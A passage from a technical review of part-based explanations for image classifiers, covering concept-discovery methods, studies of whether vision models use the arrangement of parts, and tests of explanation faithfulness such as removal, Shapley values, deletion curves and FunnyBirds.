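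The search starts with single concepts, extends the 10 best with "and", "or" and "not", keeps the 10 best results and repeats. One neuron that had seemed to detect bullrings turned out to respond to sports fields in general, apart from football fields. Allowing up to 10 concepts instead of one raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, a large relative gain, but even the longer formulas overlap poorly with most neurons.

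The formulas apply to individual pixels, so "body and handle" would pick out pixels that belong to both parts, not pictures that contain both. A cup has hardly any such pixels. "Body or handle" would cover the whole cup, and the whole bucket too. Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" for future work.

### Adding concept vectors

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, asked when it makes sense to combine concepts by adding them. A network represents a picture as a long list of numbers, or vector, and researchers can represent a concept such as "white bird" as a vector too. Their condition for two concepts to be compositional is that the vector for the combination is a weighted sum of the separate vectors:

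$$R(\text{small white}) = w_1 R(\text{small}) + w_2 R(\text{white}), \qquad w_1, w_2 > 0$$

Stein and colleagues checked whether CLIP's vectors behave like this by averaging the vectors of pictures with known labels. These averages composed fairly well. They also found that the vectors for concepts of different types, such as colour and shape, were roughly at right angles, while those for two colours were not. A method that finds good vectors for "small" and "white" separately may not give them this geometry, and adding them may then fail to pick out small white birds.

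Their own method keeps concepts for different types of property at right angles. It looks for a set of directions in which the pictures form clear groups, such as colours, and uses the centre of each group as a concept. It then removes those directions from every picture's vector and searches the remainder for another type of property. In pictures of simple coloured shapes, the resulting concepts predicted combinations perfectly. On a subset of CUB labelled by colour and size, they scored 0.648, compared with 0.663 for principal component analysis, an older technique, and 0.808 for the averages from known labels. The method's advantage on simple shapes therefore did not carry over to these bird photographs.

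A sum of vectors may be enough to represent properties of the whole bird, such as colour and size, but it is not enough for a picture with several parts or objects. The vectors for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" have the same sum whether the cube is red and the sphere blue or the other way round. This problem did not arise with the pictures of coloured shapes because each contained only one object.

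### Discovering parts without labels

*DisParQ*, from October 2026, describes a method that finds parts without species names, part labels or text. It uses DINOv2, a large image network trained on unlabelled pictures, without changing it. The method learns 1,024 part concepts for a dataset and uses at most 16 of them in any one picture. Every location belongs to exactly one concept, so the regions for the woodpecker's head and wing can't overlap.

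A single concept for "bird's head" would ignore the differences between a woodpecker's head and a sparrow's. DisParQ therefore adds an attribute, a short code for how this head differs from the concept's prototype. A second network, the decoder, then receives the following sum for each location $u$:

$$t_u = e_{p_u} + PE_u + q_{p_u}$$

The terms in each sum represent which concept is present, where it is, and what it looks like in this picture. The decoder has to reproduce DINOv2's summary of the whole image from these sums alone, and a linear layer uses the reproduction to choose a class. On CUB, this reached 89.4% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for DINOv2's own summary.

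To explain a prediction, the method removes one concept at a time, runs the decoder again and measures how far the logit falls. The four concepts with the largest drops account for 56% to 100% of the total positive drop. An explanation can therefore be short, consisting of perhaps a head, a wing and two other regions.

Removing one part at a time can underestimate the importance of parts that can replace each other. If the head or the wing alone is enough to identify the woodpecker, removing only one of them hardly changes the logit, so both look unimportant. Rathore and Tadepalli's sufficient sets would reveal this, because the head and the wing would each form a sufficient set.

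The decoder has access to each part's position, so it could in principle learn that a handle over the top indicates a bucket. But removing the handle also removes its position, so a drop in the bucket's logit doesn't show whether the handle's presence or its position mattered.

### Which rules can represent a relation?

The table compares how each method's combination rule handles the positions of the parts. It leaves out ACE because ACE scores each group of segments separately and has no rule for combining them.

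| Method | What it combines | Rule | What happens to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Similarities to stored patches | Weighted sum | Lost when only the best match counts |
| COMiX | Species of matching training pictures | Majority vote | Visible in heat maps but not compared |
| Concept bottleneck | Named attributes | Weighted sum | Included only if an attribute describes it |
| CRAFT | Discovered concepts | Sum of non-negative amounts | Left out of the concepts |
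| Language-anchored decomposition | Named concepts | Sum at each location | Visible in heat maps, then averaged out |
| Part rules | Names of sufficient parts | "And" within a rule, "or" between rules | Optional relations, added afterwards |
| Neuron formulas | Labelled pixels | "And", "or" and "not" | No relations between regions |
| Concept vectors | Properties of the whole picture | Weighted sum | Not represented |
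| DisParQ | Parts with attributes | Learned decoder | Used by the decoder, missing from the list of drops |

Only the relational version of the part rules describes how parts are arranged, and it doesn't test whether the classifier uses that arrangement. DisParQ's decoder can use the arrangement of parts, but its explanation doesn't include it. The other methods show parts without relating them to each other, although some display heat maps that a viewer could use to locate the parts.

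A sum can include a relation as one of its terms. A concept bottleneck with the attribute "handle attached to the side" could separate cups from buckets with a single weight. But people have to choose and label every useful relation in advance, and 10 kinds of part with 3 possible relations for each ordered pair of different parts give $10 \times 9 \times 3 = 270$ candidates. Biederman's theory avoids such a list by coding parts and relations separately, so that the same relation, such as "above", can apply to any pair of parts.

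### Birds that share the same parts

These differences have little effect on CUB, whose subordinate categories share nearly all their parts. A method can still tell such categories apart by how their parts look rather than by which parts they have. For example, ProtoPNet gave a clay-coloured sparrow a similarity score of 3.954 for a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for a Brewer's sparrow's head.

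ProtoPNet's training encourages such comparisons. A prototype that matched every bird's head would lie close to pictures of other species, and the training would penalise it. Concept bottlenecks get a similar result from attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In DisParQ, leaving out the attributes lowers classification accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. The part rules cannot describe appearance. "Head and wing" may correctly identify the regions that are enough for a classifier to recognise an albatross, but every other bird in the dataset also has a head and a wing. Rathore and Tadepalli accept that the same explanation can hold for several classes.

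At this level, Tanaka and Taylor's bird and dog experts also tended to describe parts by their appearance, so "a red crown" is closer to their descriptions than "a crown". But researchers can't use CUB to test explanations of basic-level categories, like the cat speaker's, in which simply having a part can be informative.

CUB also makes relations between parts seem less important than they are for other objects. A woodpecker's head, wings and tail are attached in much the same places as a sparrow's. Some relations differ, such as bill length relative to the head, but a method can ignore most of the arrangement and still identify species well. High accuracy on CUB is therefore little evidence that adding up parts would work for categories like cups and buckets.

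## Do vision models use the arrangement of parts as people do?

A list of parts is an incomplete explanation of a classifier's label if rearranging the parts, for example by moving a handle, would change the label. Otherwise, the list leaves out nothing relevant about arrangement. Arrangement matters to people, who take longer to name objects with scrambled parts and make more errors. Whether it matters to a neural network depends heavily on the network, and the evidence has changed since 2018.

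### Texture against shape

Convolutional networks were commonly thought to recognise a car by combining edges into wheels and windows, and those into a whole car. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this against the possibility that networks mainly recognise textures. They repainted pictures of objects with the surface of something else, such as a cat with elephant skin. Whether a person or network calls this picture a cat or an elephant should indicate whether they rely on shape or texture.

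The researchers made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 categories. People saw each one for 200 milliseconds and then clicked on a category, with instructions that mentioned neither shape nor texture. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For four networks trained on ImageNet, the figure ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet). These percentages exclude answers that matched neither, and many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

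The preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a ResNet-50 network on the result. The network's share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

But a network can rely on shape more than texture without using the arrangement of parts. It could classify the repainted animal as a cat from the outline of one ear, wherever that ear was.

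### Classifying from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) tested how well a network can classify pictures with no information about arrangement. Its BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that processes small patches of a picture separately. For each patch, it calculates the evidence for each of 1,000 categories. It then averages the evidence over all the patches, so the result doesn't depend on where the patches were.

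BagNet classifies images from small patches, ignoring how the patches are arranged. On ImageNet images 224 pixels wide, its top five predictions included the right category 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. Geirhos and colleagues report 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so arrangement adds fairly little to accuracy on ImageNet.

BagNet often relies on patches that are not parts of the object. It recognises a tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because people photograph the fish while holding it up. Brendel and Bethge point out that, because BagNet only adds up the evidence from each patch, five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

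In one test of whether ordinary networks behave the same way, a program scrambled each picture's layout while roughly preserving its local features. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled pictures much harder than the originals. The program does not work for newer networks such as ResNet, so this result applies only to VGG-16.

Another test covered more networks. If a network only adds up evidence from separate patches, masking several distant patches together should lower the logit $\ell$ by the sum of the separate drops:

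$$\ell(x) - \ell(x_{\text{all masked}}) = \sum_i \big[\ell(x) - \ell(x_{i\text{ masked}})\big]$$

Suppose masking either wheel of a bicycle lowers a network's bicycle logit by 2. If the network treats the wheels independently, masking both should lower the logit by 4. If it falls by 7, the network was responding to the wheels in combination. In VGG-16, patches more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, so even in 2019 BagNet resembled some networks more than others.

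### Rearranged silhouettes

Silhouettes allow a more direct test of arrangement because they have no surface texture. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reported that networks did better with silhouettes than with pictures of glass objects, but still much worse than people. In one experiment, described in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, the researchers scrambled the relations between the parts of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly, while preserving many of the local edges. They concluded from these and other tests that networks used local contours but seemed to have no access to overall shape.

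In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half of each and rejoined the halves. A bear's legs, for example, kept their outline but no longer fit its head and back. The networks did not reproduce people's sensitivity to configuration. The method is limited because flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette changes nothing, and a plain black shape can hide small changes in arrangement.

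Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues asked why people are so sensitive to relations between parts in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects*. Relations may be such good evidence of an object's category that anyone who learns to classify objects learns to use them. If so, a network trained to classify many objects should also become sensitive to relations. They examined the internal activity of convolutional networks trained this way and did not find the sensitivity that people show.

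That is evidence that learning to classify is not enough. However, these networks all learned from category labels, and many newer networks do not.

### The same pieces in a different order

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) compared a much wider range of networks in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They made pairs of pictures in which both pictures use the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. To make this pair, an image generator starts from random noise and gradually removes it. At each step, it combines a prediction for a wolf in one order with a prediction for an elephant in the other.

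A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. With nine kinds of animal, guessing succeeds on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A classifier that ignored the order of the pieces would give both pictures the same label and score zero, just as a sum of parts can't distinguish a cup from a bucket.

The researchers tested 86 trained models on 72 pairs. The table gives the scores of some of them.

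| Model | What it learned from | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Pictures with text | 78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Unlabelled pictures | 61% |
| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | Category labels | 17% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Category labels | 6% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Category labels | 1% |

People saw the same pictures for 750 milliseconds each, and the best models scored nearly as well. So it is no longer true in general that networks ignore arrangement, although many networks trained on category labels still do.

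BagNet scored close to chance even though its patches can cross the joins between the moved pieces. This also suggests that the new edges created at those joins are not enough on their own for a model to recognise the animal.

A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to its anagram score. SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the ViT-B/16 trained on category labels correctly classified 75% and 76% of ImageNet pictures, but one solved more than three times as many anagrams as the other. A preference for shape doesn't guarantee a high score either. Training on repainted pictures made networks favour shape in Geirhos and colleagues' test but had little or no effect on their anagram scores. Doshi and colleagues point out that the older test measures shape relative to texture, so a network can improve on it just by getting worse at texture.

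To find out how DINOv2 uses arrangement, they restricted its attention, which passes information between image patches. When each patch could receive information only from patches within two steps of it, the score fell sharply, especially if the restriction applied to the middle layers. When patches could receive information only from farther away, the score hardly changed.

They also compared the activity that different pictures produced inside the models. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made of the same pieces produced similar activity even if they showed different animals. By the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference, and pictures of the same animal were the most similar. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces affected similarity throughout the network.

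In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) tracked information about position and content separately through the models' layers. In models with high scores, information about position stays intact into the deeper layers, while the content of each patch comes to depend on distant parts of the picture. Removing this dependence in the middle layers made the score collapse.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that many vision transformers represent the separation between an object and its background, and that most of these use shape to make it. They tend to treat a region as the object if it is surrounded by another region or bulges outwards, two cues that also appear in research on human vision. This result revises the older view that networks respond only to local contours. The researchers who tested silhouettes and glass objects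 had suspected that networks classify photographs without first separating the object from its background.

These results do not show that the best models represent parts and relations as Biederman proposed. The pieces in the anagrams are arbitrary squares, so a square that shows a wolf's ear in one image might show a patch of an elephant's leg in the other. Doshi and colleagues say that their test does not directly examine how models combine parts. A model could solve every pair by representing ears, legs and the relations between them, or by comparing the whole layout with layouts it has learned. The experiments with scrambled objects also do not show which of these methods people use.

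### Finding parts and putting them together

A network that recognises objects through their parts has to find the parts in the picture and then work out what they form. *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) tests these abilities separately. It uses simple generated pictures in which lines make up characters and characters make up words, so the correct parts and their positions are known exactly.

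They used the pictures to study a capsule network, a type of network designed to represent objects as hierarchies of parts. Given only the pictures, it needed more examples than an ordinary convolutional network to learn to classify them. Both networks learned from far fewer examples, and performed about equally well, when they were given information about the parts. So the capsule network's main difficulty was finding the parts, and its design gave it no advantage in combining them.

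A different network, built from attention layers, was much better at combining parts. It received the positions and other properties of lines from up to three characters, in random order, and had to work out which characters they formed. With two or more layers, its error was less than a tenth that of the other networks tested. It lost this advantage with only one layer, and making the layers wider hardly helped. This fits the finding that the middle layers of DINOv2 use attention to combine distant patches. But line drawings with known parts are far simpler than photographs, so the result doesn't show that DINOv2 first finds parts and then relates them.

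Even success on new combinations doesn't prove that a network has learned reusable parts and rules. In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) trained small networks to move or rotate a single coloured object on a grid, as instructed. Two shapes, two colours and two actions gave eight combinations, four used for training and the other four for testing. A network that had learned shape, colour and action separately should cope with all eight.

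Three standard networks failed on the new combinations, and so did one designed to represent separate objects. The researchers then built two networks, each with a final layer that people could inspect. One had a built-in feature that suited one of the tasks, and it reached almost perfect accuracy on new combinations in that task. However, this accuracy came from the built-in feature, and the final layer did not contain reusable representations of objects and rules.

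These grids are very different from photographs, and the researchers set a demanding standard for a compositional representation. They expect a small number of separate features that work almost like symbols, but a network might combine information systematically in a less tidy way. Still, the study shows why good answers on rearranged objects are not enough to establish that a model represents parts and relations separately.

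### Does training on part labels help?

Another approach is to teach a network about parts directly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, collected 100 pictures from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with each object's parts outlined and named. Annotators spent about 8,000 hours labelling pictures from 910 of the categories, and the labels for the other 90 came from an earlier dataset. The researchers used the collection to train a program that labelled the parts in the rest of ImageNet's training pictures.

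They then trained a ResNet-50 to predict the object's category and, through extra layers, a map of its parts. After training, they removed these layers. The part labels could therefore influence what the network learned, but the finished network doesn't have to identify any parts before it chooses a category.

The researchers measured robustness with adversarial attacks, which make small changes to a picture's pixels to cause an error. They trained the network on such pictures, a method called adversarial training, with and without the part labels. Part labels raised its average accuracy under four kinds of attack from 19.3% to 20.8%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67.1% to 67.8%. These small improvements depended on the automatic labels. When the network learned parts only from the pictures that people had labelled, it did worse than with no part labels.

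To compare the network with people, Li and colleagues used error consistency, which measures whether two observers get the same pictures right and wrong more often than their accuracy alone would predict. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often they are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

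For example, two observers who are each right 80% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pictures by chance. If they actually agree in this way on 84%, $\kappa$ is $0.16/0.32 = 0.5$.

On distorted pictures, error consistency with people was 0.195 for the ordinary network and 0.204 with part labels. Adversarial training alone raised it to 0.252, and combining the two raised it to 0.261. Li and colleagues take this as support for the idea that part-based reasoning resembles human recognition, but part labels added only 0.009 in each comparison, while adversarial training, which involves no parts, added 0.057. Doshi and colleagues found that adversarial training hardly affects performance on anagrams, so a network's errors can become more like people's without the network becoming more sensitive to arrangement.

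The part labels also make the benefit hard to interpret. They distinguish a cat's head from a bird's head, so a network that learns them is partly learning to recognise cats and birds again. It also learns which pixels belong to the object. Comparing training with and without these labels therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from dividing the object into parts.

Li and colleagues describe earlier work by Sitawarin and colleagues that used a stricter design, in which one network produced a map of the parts and a very small classifier chose the category from that map. That work suggested that part-based models could be more robust, but it tested only 11 broad categories. When Li and colleagues trained a model with this kind of design on ImageNet, it was about as robust as their own, with 38.7% accuracy under the main attack compared with 39.1%, but it needed more than twice as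 many parameters.

The stricter design has an advantage for explanations that the accuracy figures don't reflect, because its answer has to pass through the part map. The map also records where each part is, so the final classifier could in principle distinguish a handle on the side from one over the top. But if the map already labels a region "cat's head", the model has mostly recognised the cat before the classifier receives any parts.

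### Human accuracy by other means

A model can be accurate without working as people do. For someone who only needs correct labels, this is a good reply to most of the comparisons above, and it fits the latest results. In Geirhos and colleagues' original experiments, networks were much worse than people at recognising silhouettes. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes of the same kind, and 34 of the models were more accurate than the human observers.

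Only four of those 34 models, all commercial models that answer in words, matched the error consistency that people have with one another. The other 30 had a median of 78% of the human level, so they shared many of people's errors but were still recognisably different. Some of the models that don't answer in words had help from a simple classifier, which the researchers fitted to the models' internal activity using other silhouettes. Because the silhouettes were intact, a model might also recognise one from a distinctive stretch of outline without using the overall arrangement.

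SigLIP was more accurate than people on the silhouettes but shared little of their pattern of errors. Yet a SigLIP model had one of the highest scores on the anagrams, so a model can be sensitive to arrangement and still make errors on different pictures than people do. CLIP, which learns from similar data, was about as accurate as people and came close to their error consistency.

Some models resemble people more closely. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* describes models trained on sequences of views and information about the camera's movement. They matched people's judgements of three-dimensional shape without any training on the task, and they also predicted people's errors and response times. Their training was more like walking around an object than being taught its parts, so this similarity does not imply that they divide objects into the parts that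 people name.

The reply about other means is much weaker as a defence of a part-based explanation, because a faithful explanation has to describe how the model reached its answer. For BagNet, a list of patches and the evidence from each is an exact explanation. Adding that the handle is attached to the side of the cup would make the explanation sound more human, but it would also make it false, because BagNet never uses that relation.

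DINOv2 has the opposite problem. Its patches exchange information over long distances, which lets it respond to the arrangement of parts. But this exchange can cause leakage, so the weight that an explanation gives to a handle may include the effect of the handle's position. DisParQ could have this problem because it builds its explanations from DINOv2.

A model's accuracy doesn't show which of these problems an explanation has. The two versions of ViT-B/16 were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, and someone could explain a label from either by pointing to the same ears and whiskers. But the version that solved 78% of the anagrams is more likely to have used how those features were arranged, and the explanation would leave out that arrangement.

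## How can a part-based explanation be tested for faithfulness?

The explanation "a bird, because of this beak and these wings" implies that the score for "bird" would have been lower without the beak. Researchers can check this by changing the picture, or something inside the model, and measuring the effect on the output. These tests meet Jacovi and Goldberg's condition that human judgement of whether an explanation looks sensible should play no role.

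### Removing a part or keeping only that part

The most direct test is to remove one part, run the model again and record how far the logit drops. If the explanation gives each part a score, the tester can compare the scores with the drops. The two are usually on different scales, so testers tend to compare only their order, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated.

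Removing a part shows whether it mattered when all the other parts were present. If the score falls only slightly, the model may still use the part, because another part may supply the same evidence. The opposite test keeps the part and removes all the others, which shows whether the part is enough alone. A part can pass one test and fail the other, so Sivaprasad and colleagues list necessity and sufficiency as separate requirements.

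### What two parts contribute together

The two tests can also disagree about how much a part matters. Suppose a model gives these scores for "bird":

| Parts in the picture | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Beak only | 2 |
| Wings only | 1 |
| Beak and wings | 4 |

Removing the beak from the whole bird lowers the score from 4 to 1, and removing only the wings lowers it from 4 to 2. These drops add up to 5, more than the whole bird's score of 4, while the scores for the parts alone add up to only 3. Both sets of measurements are correct. They give different totals because the beak adds 2 points without the wings and 3 points with them.

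The difference is an interaction between the parts. If $v$ is the score for a set of parts, the interaction is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{beak}) - v(\text{wings}) + v(\text{none}) = 4 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 1$$

This point depends on both parts being present. The removal test counts it twice, once for each part, and testing each part alone leaves it out.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer a compromise. They add the parts in every possible order and average what each part contributes when it arrives. For a set $N$ of $n$ parts, the value of part $i$ is

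$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The beak adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 2.5. The wings add 1 if they come first and 2 if they come second, so their value is 1.5. These values add up to 4, but only because the method splits the pair's extra point equally between the two parts.

Someone who read the Shapley values as independent contributions would expect a score of 2.5 for the beak alone, but the model gives 2. A different model, which scored 0 for neither part, 2.5 for the beak, 1.5 for the wings and 4 for both, would have the same Shapley values and no interaction. A list that scored the single parts correctly, with 2 for the beak and 1 for the wings, would fall 1 point short for the whole bird. No list of independent parts can therefore be complete for this model. A complete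 explanation needs a third entry, worth 1 point, for having both parts.

Interactions can also be negative when one part can replace another. If the score is 3 with the beak, 3 with the wings and 3 with both, the interaction is −3 and each part has a Shapley value of 1.5.

Measuring every combination soon becomes impractical, since five parts need 32 versions of each picture and 16 parts need 65,536. One alternative is to build a model that has separate terms for pairs. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) describes a classifier whose logit is an exact sum of terms for up to six parts and the 15 pairs they can form. Adding the pairs raised its accuracy on CUB from 89.2% to 90.0%, and by 2.9 percentage points on the quarter of pictures that were hardest to classify from single parts. Single parts therefore supplied most of the useful evidence about these birds.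 However, the classifier calculates a pair's term from both parts, so unlike the interaction above, the term can repeat evidence that either part gives alone.

None of these measurements tests arrangement. For that, a tester has to move a part, such as a cup's handle, and keep it visible.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests an explanation's whole ranking of parts or pixels by importance, whereas removing one part at a time gives a separate result for each part. The tester removes the highest-ranked part or pixel, then the next, and records the model's score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly. An insertion curve starts with an empty picture and adds the highest-ranked parts first, so a good ranking should make the score rise quickly.

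Testers summarise a curve by the area under it. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) divides each score by the score for the whole image and averages the results. It uses logits rather than probabilities, because a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes.

In the example, deleting the beak first gives scores of 4, 1 and 0, which average 0.42 after dividing each by 4. Deleting the wings first gives 4, 2 and 0, which average 0.50 after the same division. Lower is better for deletion, so the beak should come first. Insertion, where higher is better, gives the same order, with an average of 0.50 for the beak first and 0.42 for the wings first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give 0.08 for the beak first and −0.08 for the wings first.

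But the curves depend only on the order of the parts. An explanation that gave the beak 99% of the credit would get the same result as one that gave it 60%, provided both ranked the parts in the same order. The curve also falls eventually in any order if enough parts are deleted, so testers need a comparison. Tomczyk and colleagues report how much better an explanation's order does than a random one. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses random deletions of the same number of regions as a control.

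### Swapping a part

A tester can also replace a part with the same part from another class, such as a sparrow's head with a gull's, so that the bird remains complete. If the explanation is faithful, the evidence credited to the head should now favour the gull, and the evidence credited to the other parts should stay the same. If the new head still counts as evidence for the sparrow, that evidence is coming from somewhere other than the head.

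Tomczyk and colleagues ran this test on their own classifier. On datasets of similar categories, the replacement part favoured the class it came from in 57% to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%. The terms for the other parts changed by at most 0.044.

The result depends on the choice of donor. If two species have nearly identical wings, swapping the wings should hardly affect the score, even if the model relies heavily on them. A swap can also leave a visible seam or a mismatch in lighting, and the model may respond to that instead of the new part.

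### Changing a concept's value

In a concept bottleneck model, a tester can change a concept's predicted value directly, without editing the picture, as Koh and colleagues did. If changing the value for "red crown" changes the predicted species, the model uses that value, but the value may not describe the crown. The model's first stage, which predicts the concepts, might have based it on the bark behind the bird. To rule that out, the tester has to recolour the crown in the picture and check that the value changes, then alter the bark and check that the value stays the same.

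Researchers can make similar changes inside an ordinary network after finding a direction in its activity that corresponds to a concept. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* notes that the results depend on the pictures used to find that direction. For example, a "red crown" direction found using only pictures of woodpeckers on trees may partly represent trees.

### Randomising the weights

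Another test is to damage the model and see whether its explanations change. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 check in which researchers gradually replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and compared the explanations before and after. The researchers also trained networks on random labels, which leave nothing real to learn about the classes. Some methods depended only on the input picture. A method that simply traced outlines would behave like this, since it would highlight the beak and wings for any network.

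An explanation that fails this test stays the same when the model changes, so it can't reflect how the model works. Passing shows much less, because an explanation can depend on the model's weights and still credit the wrong part.

### FunnyBirds

Most of these tests need a picture with a part cleanly removed, which is hard to make from a photograph. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided the problem by drawing their own birds with 3D graphics software. Each bird has a plain body and five removable parts, with 4 types of beak, 6 of wings, 4 of feet, 3 of eyes and 9 of tail, which makes 2,592 possible species. They picked 50 at random and produced 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A person who had learned the species identified 97.4% of the test pictures correctly.

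When the software removes a beak, it redraws whatever was behind the beak, so the image has no hole. The networks' training images also included birds with missing parts. A bird without a beak might belong to several species, and all of those species counted as equally correct during training.

Hesse and colleagues measured a part's real importance by removing it and recording the fall in the logit. They then converted each type of explanation into the same form, the importance it assigned to each part. For a heat map, they added up the heat inside the part's outline. For a prototype, they multiplied its similarity score by its weight and credited the result to the parts inside its box.

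They then calculated three scores between 0 and 1. Correctness compares the two sets of importances by rank:

$$\text{correctness} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, so 0 means no relation, and 0.5 does not mean that half the ranks are correct. With five parts, swapping the first and second ranks lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.9, and swapping the first and last lowers it to −0.6.

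Completeness combines several checks on the parts that an explanation treats as important. Keeping only these parts should preserve the label, and removing them should change it. They should include enough parts to identify the species and exclude any whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%. Contrastivity tests whether the explanation changes depending on which species' score it explains. If a bird shares its beak and feet with one species and its wings and tail with another, an explanation of the first species' score should emphasise the beak and feet.

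Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, and the table gives some of the results. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel as a blank image gradually changes into the picture. RISE covers the picture with many random masks and records which areas are visible when the network's score is high. BagNet and B-cos networks have built-in explanations.

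| Method | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
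| RISE | ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| B-cos | Modified ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The methods generally scored lowest on correctness. Even the highest correctness score, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58, and ProtoPNet's score of 0.24 corresponds to a negative correlation. Most methods were much better at identifying the important parts than at ranking them. The same method could do well on one network and badly on another, so a good result for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 is weak evidence that it will do well on a vision transformer.

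Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of importance assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which real models need not do. For example, if the beak and the wings can replace each other, the 5% rule treats both as unimportant and penalises an explanation that mentions them. BagNet may have done best partly because its calculation nearly fits this assumption.

An explanation can also score well on completeness by naming a set of parts that the network doesn't use, since several sets may each be enough to identify a species. The checks that keep or remove parts can catch this mistake because they run the network again.

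### When the edited picture is unlike the training pictures

Outside synthetic datasets, removing a part such as a beak usually means painting over it. A network trained on ordinary photographs has never seen a sparrow with a grey patch over its face. If the network's score for "sparrow" falls, the beak may have been important, or the network may just behave unpredictably on unfamiliar pictures. This is the main objection to tests that edit pictures, and it applies even more to tests that keep only one part, because they cover almost the whole picture.

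One response is to try several kinds of fill. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, the mean colour and a blurred copy. Averaging makes it harder to choose a fill that favours one method, but it doesn't help if all the fills are misleading.

Picard and colleagues tested the deletion and insertion curves themselves, using 11 fills and more than 15 explanation methods. On a ResNet-50, the ranking of the methods by deletion changed greatly with the fill. They proved that this can happen even with a model that just multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In an invented example, pixel A has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and pixel B has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 3. Setting each pixel to zero changes the score by 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, so A seems more important. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the score by 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so B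 seems more important. Both results are correct because they measure the effects of different changes to the pixels.

Insertion gave a steadier ranking than deletion because about 80% of its score came from pictures very unlike the training data, compared with about 20% for deletion. Insertion relies on such pictures because its curve starts with an image that is all fill. A stable ranking is therefore not enough to show that insertion measures faithfulness.

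No existing fill both removed information well and kept the pictures reasonably normal. With most fills, the network confidently assigned a class even to a completely filled picture, so a picture that looks blank to a person may still lead a network to favor one class. Picard and colleagues instead generated a fill that brings the input to a network's last layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise, but each network needs its own fill.

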